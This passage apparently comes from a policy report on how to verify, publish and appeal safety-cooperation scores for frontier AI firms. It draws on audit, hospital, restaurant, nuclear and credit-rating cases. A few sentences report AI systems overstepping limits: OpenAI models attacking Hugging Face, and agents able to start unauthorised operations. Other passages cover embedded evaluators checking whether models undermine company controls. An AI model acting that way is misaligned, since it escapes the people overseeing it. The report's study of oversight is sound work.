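| Letting rivals or outsiders test models | Confirmation by the testers, who can also list the requests the firm refused | Models the testers did not know existed |
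| Keeping its own public limits | Continuous access, because a firm can train a model without announcing it | Plans that only a few executives know |
| Publishing safety methods | The publication, which anyone can read and try out | Methods the firm held back |
| Supporting common standards | Inspection of whether the firm follows the standard | Private lobbying against it |

Sharing between two firms is easier to check than most cooperation because each side has a record of it. Each firm can give the scorer's clearing house a list of the warnings it sent and received, without seeing the other's list. If both firms list a warning from A to B, A gets the credit. If only A lists it, A may have invented it, or B may have lost it or kept quiet to hurt a competitor, so the clearing house asks for the dated message. If the firms send every warning through the clearing house, its date stamp settles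 most of these disputes.

Tests between rivals can be checked the same way. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic published a report on its findings, which VentureBeat quoted. That report is better evidence that OpenAI opened its models to testing than OpenAI's own account would be. But two firms can still agree to vouch for each other, and matching lists do not show that the sender shared everything it knew.

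### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a false claim gains a firm *g* points and the scorer exposes it with probability *p*. A firm that is caught loses the gain and pays a further penalty of *F* points. The firm therefore keeps *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *F* with probability *p*, so on average a lie earns it:

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

Lying stops paying once this is zero or less, which means that:

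*F* ≥ *g* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The table applies this to a false claim worth 15 points.

| Chance of exposure | Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Penalty for a 15-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 135 |
| 20% | 4 | 60 |
| 33% | 2 | 30 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 |

A firm cannot lose 135 points in a year on a 100-point scale. A firm that deserves a score of 60 can lose at most 60 points, so the scorer would have to expose at least 20% of such claims even if it cut the firm's score to zero.

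The chance *p* that a false claim is exposed depends on how often the scorer checks and how good each check is. If the scorer checks a fifth of all claims and catches half of the false ones it checks, *p* is only 10%. Asking the recipient instead of reading the firm's own file might catch nearly all of them, which would raise *p* to almost 20% and cut the necessary penalty by more than half with the same number of checks.

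The scorer can also avoid putting many points on one claim. Suppose it replaces a 15-point claim with five claims worth 3 points each, checks a fifth of them at random, and always recognises a false claim when it checks one. A single lie then gains 3 points, and a 12-point penalty is enough to deter it. If the scorer also checks all of a firm's claims after finding a false one, a firm that lies about all five has a 67% chance of losing all 15 points, so the same 12-point penalty is more than enough.

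Where large claims are unavoidable, the penalty for a false one has to last longer than a year. Deducting 27 points a year for five years comes to 135 points, though the deduction would need to be larger for a firm that cares less about later years. The scorer could also refuse, for several years, to accept anything that firm reports unless an outsider has confirmed it. Firms could also pay a deposit when they join and forfeit it if they lie, but a firm that dislikes the terms can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

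The formula assumes that firms judge a lie by its average payoff. A company that dreads a scandal can be deterred by a smaller penalty than the formula gives, while a manager who will collect a bonus and leave before anyone checks needs a larger one. Heavy penalties also frighten honest firms if they apply to mistakes. A firm that counts a missing survey answer as a "no" should have to correct it, and it should lose 60 points only for a claim it knew to be false.

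### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

All of this assumes that the checker is honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost up to 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

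The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random 233 of them entered a reformed system, and the other 240 continued as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
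4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, where a reading complies without looking suspiciously low, but the repeat measurements placed only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

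The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come only from hiring auditors who were more honest. The reformed plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

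The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could offset the effect of higher pay with a bribe, and rechecking would do less if auditors could still expect to be rehired for being lenient. Some cheating continued under the reform, with auditors still placing 39% of plants just below the particulate limit when only 14% belonged there. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

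A scorer of AI firms could copy most of this, but two conditions that helped in Gujarat are missing. The engineers could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can repeat last month's conversation about whether to warn a rival, so AI firms would have to keep dated records for a second checker to read. The Gujarat regulator also had power to punish that a scorer does not have of its own. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants.

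### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies tried self-regulation without this kind of checking. The American industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India, and required its members to follow common codes on safety and pollution. At first the programme had neither outside inspectors nor explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly.

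Companies choose whether to join, so part of the gap may reflect which kinds of companies joined. But the result is another strong reason not to treat membership of a safety body as evidence of safe conduct. The association later required members to obtain outside certification. Such certificates mainly cover a company's procedures and records, and the company normally hires the certifier itself. Someone scoring AI firms who accepted such certificates would learn that a firm has a procedure for warning its rivals, but not whether the firm follows it.

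### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The accord's external auditors have barely begun work, but a few evaluators already work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for placing them there. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but models can cause harm earlier. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked the AI company Hugging Face well before that stage.

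Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR now had employee-like access. The team's six members use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

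In November OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors". Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls, and METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

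The published terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and duration** | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Internal tools, data and staff, though Anthropic can decline requests | Selected models, training data and records, and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier runs |
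| **Publication** | Its own conclusions, with no veto | Two reports | A report on released models only |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

In September, Altman promised employee-like access, but critics say OpenAI has not provided it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet,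 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo's agreement limits what a scorer could learn from Apollo, which cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had decided not to warn its rivals about a flaw, Apollo would have a lead but could not yet report it. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. A scorer can use a list of refusals directly, and few companies would disclose one voluntarily.

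None of the assignments OpenAI has announced includes checking whether it shares warnings with its rivals. In his September pledge, Amodei did say that embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps its commitments and should report incidents, but METR's first big report from inside Anthropic was about how fast AI is speeding up research. A scorer would have to ask for evaluators to check cooperation too. That would take little extra work, because an evaluator who already reads incident records could compare a random sample of them with the warnings the company sent out.

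### What METR could not publish

The report on research speed shows how much a scorer can learn from an insider. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

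Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say where a redaction affected its findings, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

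Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report also exposed a difference between what the company said in public and in private. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but Anthropic left out its own doubt about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

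A scorer can rely on the fact that METR had the access it describes, reached its conclusion without a veto, and told readers what was missing. METR also published criticism that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. But the scorer cannot check how METR got from the hidden evidence to its estimate, or tell whether another competent team would have read the evidence the same way. METR's own staff were not unanimous. The estimate is expert opinion, so a scorer should give it more weight than a company's statement and less than a finding that others can reproduce.

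The scorer should not deduct points for every redaction, since some hidden details could help rivals train stronger models faster. It could instead ask the evaluator narrow questions whose answers reveal no trade secrets, such as how many of 20 randomly chosen incidents the firm reported to its rivals within a week. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could then check a random fifth of the answers against the same files, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the readings.

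Answers of this kind would be most useful if several firms gave them at once. METR has already run a shared exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and tentatively planned another for late 2026. METR found that AI agents inside the firms could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to shut down. A joint report also makes it harder for one firm to blame an awkward result on an unusual test.

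### Who appoints and pays the checker

Payment is the easier half of the problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It can afford to refuse fees because, by its own announcement, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing power, equipment and workspace.

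The companies still choose who gets access. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has disclosed those ties and the fact that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its November criticisms, which are decent evidence that it does not simply protect the company that gives it access. But an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did when plants could hire someone else the next year.

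A scorer could weaken that incentive by drawing the evaluator at random from a list of qualified organisations and paying it a fixed fee from a fund to which every scored firm contributes. Firms would need a right to object to individual people over security or conflicts of interest, but they should have to tell the scorer why. Access should last for a fixed term, and a firm that ends it early should lose the credit it earned for granting access. The Gujarat experiment does not show that firms would agree to contribute, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

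Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms working in its first year, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR examined one company and a second evaluator had to recheck its work, there might be only two or three candidates, and the company could easily guess which one would be chosen. Accountants and security firms could handle simpler checks, such as matching warnings with receipts, leaving the specialists free for questions that require understanding the models.

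## Publishing the scores

A scorer that has checked its evidence still has to decide who sees the result. The usual argument for publishing it has four premises:

1. An audience notices the score.
2. The audience treats firms differently because of it.
3. Firms care.
4. The cheapest way to improve the score is to cooperate more.

Publishing the scores achieves little if nobody notices them, acts on them or cares about them, and it does harm if gaming them is easier than cooperating, because it raises the reward for gaming. Nobody has properly tested whether these conditions hold for AI companies, but researchers have tested them for hospitals and restaurants.

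### Who notices a score, and who acts on it

In autumn 2001 a cooperative of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, published a report that compared 24 local hospitals on deaths and complications. The cooperative listed the best hospitals first and distributed the report with the local newspaper and to employees' homes. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals. They randomly assigned each of the 98 to receive either a private report on its own performance or no report.

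Many people noticed the public report. In Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), *Hospital Performance Reports*, 40% of people interviewed before its release could name a poorly rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, 63% could do so just after its release and 46% two years later. But within two years, only 10% of this group had used the report to choose or recommend a hospital, and the researchers found no shift in patients from low-rated to high-rated hospitals. Most local doctors worked with a single hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too.

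Restaurant customers can easily go to a competitor. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card in the window with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspection results with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but before the cards, a restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

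Where people see the score also matters. When the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores in San Francisco, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12%, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%.

A person who pays monthly for a chatbot can switch as easily as a diner can change restaurants, but a bank that has built its software around one company's models is, like the patients in Madison, less free to switch. The scorer should therefore try to get its grades into the documents that large buyers use to choose a supplier, so that buyers see them before switching becomes expensive.

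### Firms that care without losing customers

Nine months after the Wisconsin report, Hibbard and colleagues asked all three groups of hospitals what they were doing to improve. They later checked how the hospitals with poor obstetrics scores had fared after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
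| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that still scored low two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds | Almost two-thirds |

The hospitals with private reports knew just as much about their own results, but most did not act on them. Managers at the publicly rated hospitals correctly expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share. Firms may therefore respond to a public score even if no customer leaves, because they could still lose face in front of neighbours, donors and staff. This makes the second premise less important than it looks.

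The experiment has weaknesses. The 24 public hospitals were not chosen at random, and the employers' group had already been pressing them on quality. The hospitals also reported their own activities. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted the two-year results for hospital size and differences in variance, the public and private groups improved about equally, mainly because one large public hospital had got worse. Without that hospital, the public group was clearly ahead, so the result is fragile.

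Wisconsin may also have been an unusually favourable case. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities with similar report cards and found that the effects varied greatly. Some cards achieved less because employers and hospitals fought over the method, the goals or whether to publish at all.

### Whether a better score means better conduct

The fourth premise has the weakest support. When Hibbard and colleagues asked the publicly rated hospitals how their scores would improve, 62% mentioned efforts to improve care. But 15% said the scores would rise only because staff would change how they coded patients' records. That is a lot of hospitals to admit this, and others may have expected the same without saying so.

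In Los Angeles, restaurant inspection scores rose by about 5% after the grade cards appeared. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Either the kitchens had become cleaner or the inspectors more lenient. Jin and Leslie therefore looked for evidence that neither restaurants nor inspectors controlled, and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

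Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited that figure in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). But when Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26, the effect disappeared. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and illness was still falling when grading began. The original method produced the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades.

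Jin and Leslie accepted in their 2019 reply that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that such an effect was implausible over 55,000 square miles. Inspectors needed months to visit all the restaurants in Los Angeles, yet the supposed effect appeared throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak, which investigators traced mainly to one large egg ranch, is a much better explanation.

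Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that customers noticed the grades still stands. But without evidence that illness fell, it is hard to rule out that inspectors became more generous. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable.

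Anyone who scores AI firms should expect the same doubt. If the firms' scores rise after publication, the scorer will need evidence that doesn't come from its own reviewers, such as the number of shared warnings that led another company to fix a flaw.

### The nuclear industry's private ratings

American nuclear power companies took the opposite approach. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a panel set up by President Carter recommended creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO inspects its members' plants and rates each one from 1, the best, to 4. It does not publish the ratings, but it shares them among the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know it is badly run. IBEW, the electrical workers' union, reports that one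 plant in Arkansas went from a 3 to a 1 in two years.

The executives have good reason to care about one another's ratings. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator also has to help pay for a major accident at any plant. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, describes this as a strong incentive for operators to monitor one another.

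Insurers add to the pressure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. One mutual company insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a plant that lost its cover would struggle to find another insurer.

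Privacy also makes it easier for staff to be candid with inspectors, as confidential reporting does in aviation. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO shares its ratings with rivals whose opinions matter to those being rated, whereas each private report in Wisconsin went only to the hospital it covered. The Wisconsin results therefore do not show that INPO's approach fails.

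The main objection to secret ratings is that outsiders cannot check them. People who live near a plant do not know whether it has a 1 or a 4, and independent researchers cannot test whether a 1 means the plant is safe. The United States has had no comparable accident since 1979, but the NRC has regulated the plants throughout, so nobody can say how much credit INPO deserves. Secret ratings can also become an excuse for weaker public oversight. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified plans to inspect plants less often by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

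### What AI firms would have to accept

INPO works under conditions that AI companies do not yet meet.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm takes part | Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member | SpaceXAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum |
| Firms share the loss from an accident | The law makes all operators contribute | Firms share the damage to reputation, but no similar law is known |
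| Somebody attaches a price to poor practice | Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover | No comparable arrangement is known |
| A regulator stands behind the private body | The NRC licenses and inspects every plant | The White House accord is voluntary |
| Members can afford to be open with one another | Utilities mostly serve different regions | Firms compete for the same customers and engineers |

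Universal membership is hard to keep even in the nuclear industry. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. A former NRC official explained that start-ups question anything that does not directly add to their profits. AI companies under pressure to release their next model would probably do the same.

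The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but not replace it. The oil industry's main trade association had promoted voluntary safety practices while opposing a mandatory safety system and better rules for reporting incidents. An AI body that rated its members privately should therefore not lobby for them.

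Under a different proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), frontier developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures about how far they had automated AI research. Government examiners, who would be independent of the companies, would test the developers' models and inspect their safety practices.

Until such a system exists, an AI scorer should publish its grades and keep the underlying incident reports confidential. It could also hold a meeting like INPO's, where chief executives see their detailed results side by side, with anything commercially sensitive removed.

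### What public grades have done so far

The Future of Life Institute has published grades for AI companies since 2024. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in its survey at first, but that the survey was now "having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Five of eight companies answered it for the December 2025 edition and five of nine for the July 2026 edition. The number of respondents stayed the same because Meta started answering and xAI stopped, and the share fell only because the Institute added a ninth company, Mistral.

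Meta's response shows that a public score can prompt a firm to cooperate, though its influence may not extend to more demanding steps. In December the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the survey, take part in international voluntary standards and sign the EU Code of Practice. By July Meta had completed the survey, the least demanding of the three, but had not signed the Code.

Companies backed away from more demanding commitments. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

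The record can't show whether publication works. There is no comparison group of similar ungraded companies, and the four might have abandoned their pledges sooner if nobody had been watching. Competition had also increased, and some companies said they would pause only if their rivals did. The lower scores may partly reflect changes to the Index, since two of the eight reviewers left, one joined, and the Institute added two indicators.

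The Index also barely penalised the retreat. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for giving up its pledge, but between the two editions the grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- and its total score fell by only 0.01. Even a company that cared a great deal about its grade would have had little reason to keep the pledge.

A new scorer could learn more from even a rough copy of the Wisconsin design than from comparing this year's average with last year's. With six firms and twelve indicators, the scorer would have 72 marks. It could send each firm all of its own marks, publish a random half in the first year, and see whether the published ones improved faster. Firms might neglect the unpublished indicators, which would make publication look more effective than it is.

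### How much detail to publish

England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, used to give each school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In November 2022 its inspectors rated Caversham Primary School in Reading good in every area except leadership, which they rated inadequate because of failures in safeguarding. That made the school's overall grade inadequate. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, and a coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death. The government ended overall grades for state schools in September 2024, and Ofsted now grades several areas separately on a report card.

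The single word caused distress. It also gave parents very little information, because they could not use it to tell a school with poor teaching from one with good teaching but poor safeguarding records. Similarly, an AI firm that shares every warning but publishes no research could get the same C as a firm that does the reverse.

A long report won't work if nobody reads it. Hibbard and colleagues thought that Wisconsin's report worked partly because readers could see at once which hospitals were best and worst. If a scorer publishes only the details, newspapers will probably invent their own headline grade. It is better to publish a broad grade with the indicator marks directly beneath it.

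| What to publish | What readers can do with it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Headline grade | Notice it and remember it | It hides opposite strengths and weaknesses |
| Indicator marks | See what a firm does well and badly | Firms concentrate on the easiest marks |
| Evidence and reasoning | Find mistakes and challenge judgements | It may reveal security flaws or trade secrets |
| Weights | Recalculate the score with their own priorities | Firms can work out the cheapest extra point |
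| Reviewer disagreement | Judge how far to trust small differences | Firms may lobby reviewers whom they can identify |

Stelling and colleagues already publish their weights and evidence, but scorecards usually leave out how much reviewers disagreed. The Future of Life Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers who gave them.

### How uncertain a rank can be

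In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that anyone who ranks schools or hospitals should also show how uncertain each rank is. The uncertainty is often so large that readers can separate only the best from the worst.

Suppose seven reviewers mark each AI firm, and their marks for any one firm have a standard deviation of 13 points. The standard error of the firm's average, which measures how far it would typically move with a different set of reviewers, is 13 ÷ √7, or about 5. The standard error of the difference between two firms' averages is 5 × √2, or about 7. The averages therefore have to be about 14 points apart before a reader can be 95% confident that the firms differ.

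| Firm | Score | Published rank | Ranks that the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 67 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 63 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| E | 52 | 5 | 3 to 6 |
| F | 40 | 6 | 5 or 6 |

D could be the best of the six. If reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that B is really better than A. The scores show that A and B are better than E and F, but they don't justify a headline about who came first. The ranges also measure only disagreement between reviewers. If all seven believed the same false claim by a firm, their marks would agree closely and still be wrong.

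Readers may eventually ignore grades that change mostly by chance. Ho and colleagues mention research finding that school grades affected house prices at first but had less influence over time because they were so erratic. A scorer that puts A, B, C and D in the same band will get less press coverage in its first year, but people are more likely to trust it by its fifth year.

### What should stay private

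Publishing some evidence would do more harm than good. If a firm warns its rivals about a way to make models help with a biological weapon, the scorer can publish how quickly the firm sent the warning, but not the method. The scorer can publish a general description once every recipient has repaired the flaw. It should also withhold the names of staff who reported problems, details of how firms guard their models' weights, and firms' launch and computing plans.

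Embarrassment is not a good enough reason for secrecy. A firm may dislike readers learning that it took three weeks to answer warnings, but that fact would not help an attacker or a competitor much. When the scorer or a firm withholds something, the public report should say what kind of information is missing, why, and which mark depends on it. If a firm's mark for sharing incidents is based on 40 warnings and the scorer cannot describe 12 of them, the report should say that readers cannot check 30% of the evidence.

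An average can reveal a firm's secrets when it covers only a few firms. Suppose only two companies ran a certain test, and the scorer reports that they spent an average of 50 days on it. A company that spent 30 days can work out that its rival spent 70. The scorer should publish an average only if it covers at least four or five firms, and should give a broad range instead if one firm could dominate the figure.

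## The right to appeal a score

Every scorer makes mistakes, as the Future of Life Institute did when it printed a reply about a Google model in OpenAI's column. An appeal lets a firm get a mistake corrected, but a firm can also use appeals to raise its score without cooperating more. The rights that the appeal process gives the firm largely determine which of these happens.

### Five rights, and who should grant them

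People use the word "appeal" for at least five different rights.

| Right | What the firm gets | Private scorer | Public authority whose score has legal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before publication | Its draft score, some days early | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of facts | A new mark if the scorer got a fact wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for a grade | An explanation of each mark | Yes, in a few sentences | Yes, in enough detail for a judge to test |
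| Review by someone else | A second decision from a person who had no part in the first | Yes, on facts and procedure | Yes, on matters of judgement too |
| Recourse to a court | A ruling that binds the scorer | Only under ordinary law, such as defamation | Yes |

A private grade is an opinion that buyers can ignore, so a firm that deserved a B and got a C loses some reputation but no legal right. A public authority's score can cut a firm's income or bar it from a market, so the firm needs to be able to appeal to someone with power over the authority. A private scorer that already publishes its evidence and reasoning can grant the third right with almost no extra work.

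A private score can also come to have legal effects without the scorer's consent. If a government decided to buy AI only from firms with at least a B, the grade would determine which firms could win public contracts. Because the government gave the grade that legal effect, the government should provide the review and the access to a court.

### The Medicare rating that turned on one phone call

Private insurers provide Medicare cover to Americans through the Medicare Advantage programme. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which also rates nursing homes, gives their plans up to five stars and pays bonuses for good ratings. One measure is based on test calls that people posing as customers make to the insurers' call centres.

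In 2024 a French-speaking test caller phoned UnitedHealthcare, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants UnitedHealth Group’s Request for New ‘Star Rating’* (2024). The line stayed open for more than eight minutes. RISE Health's *Judge orders CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's 2025 Star ratings* reports that the recording picked up faint breathing, but the caller never asked the required opening question, and the insurer's representative eventually hung up. CMS counted the call as a failure. UnitedHealthcare said that this one call had cut its rating on the measure from five stars to four and would cause substantial losses, Healthcare Finance News reported.

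On 22 November 2024 Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, ordered CMS to recalculate the rating without the call and publish the result. According to Healthcare Dive, he found that CMS had broken its own guidelines on how to assess a call and had unlawfully left the decision to a private contractor. He rejected the argument that CMS had treated UnitedHealthcare worse than Elevance, another insurer, which had won a case over a test call.

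UnitedHealthcare had pointed out the mistake months earlier, and CMS had not corrected it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare wins 2025 star ratings lawsuit requiring CMS to recalculate results*. A working right to correct facts would probably have settled the matter without a lawsuit. The case was the third over star ratings that CMS had lost in recent months, and several other insurers had sued that year. In January 2025, CMS planned to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Medicare Agency to Appeal UnitedHealth ‘Star Rating’ Decision* (2025).

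The judge could compare what CMS did with what its guidelines told it to do, which is much easier for an outsider than deciding how good UnitedHealthcare's call centre was. If a scorer of AI firms writes down how it marks each indicator, its mistakes become easier to prove, which is a good reason to write the rules down.

Given the ruling on the contractor, an American agency that adopted a private body's safety grades as its own might face the same objection unless Congress had authorised it. But that ruling came from a single district court and concerned only one agency.

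### One or two days' notice in the European Union

The European Union (2024) regulates credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. An agency must tell the borrower its rating and the main grounds for it at least a full working day before publication, so that the borrower can point out factual errors. The notice period can start only during the borrower's working hours, according to *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the agencies. Investors can also see whether the agency changed the rating after privately showing it to the borrower, because the agency must disclose this.

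The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) covers ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. A company gets two full working days' notice, but only before its first rating. It can ask to see the data behind the rating free of charge. The law describes this as "a pure fact-checking tool" and forbids the company from influencing the method or the result.

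ESMA's *Scope of two working day notification period* (2026) explains that the two working days cover the notice and the company's request for the data, but not necessarily the time to check the data. After that, the rater may publish without waiting for comments, so a company could receive a large file on Thursday afternoon and see the rating published on Friday.

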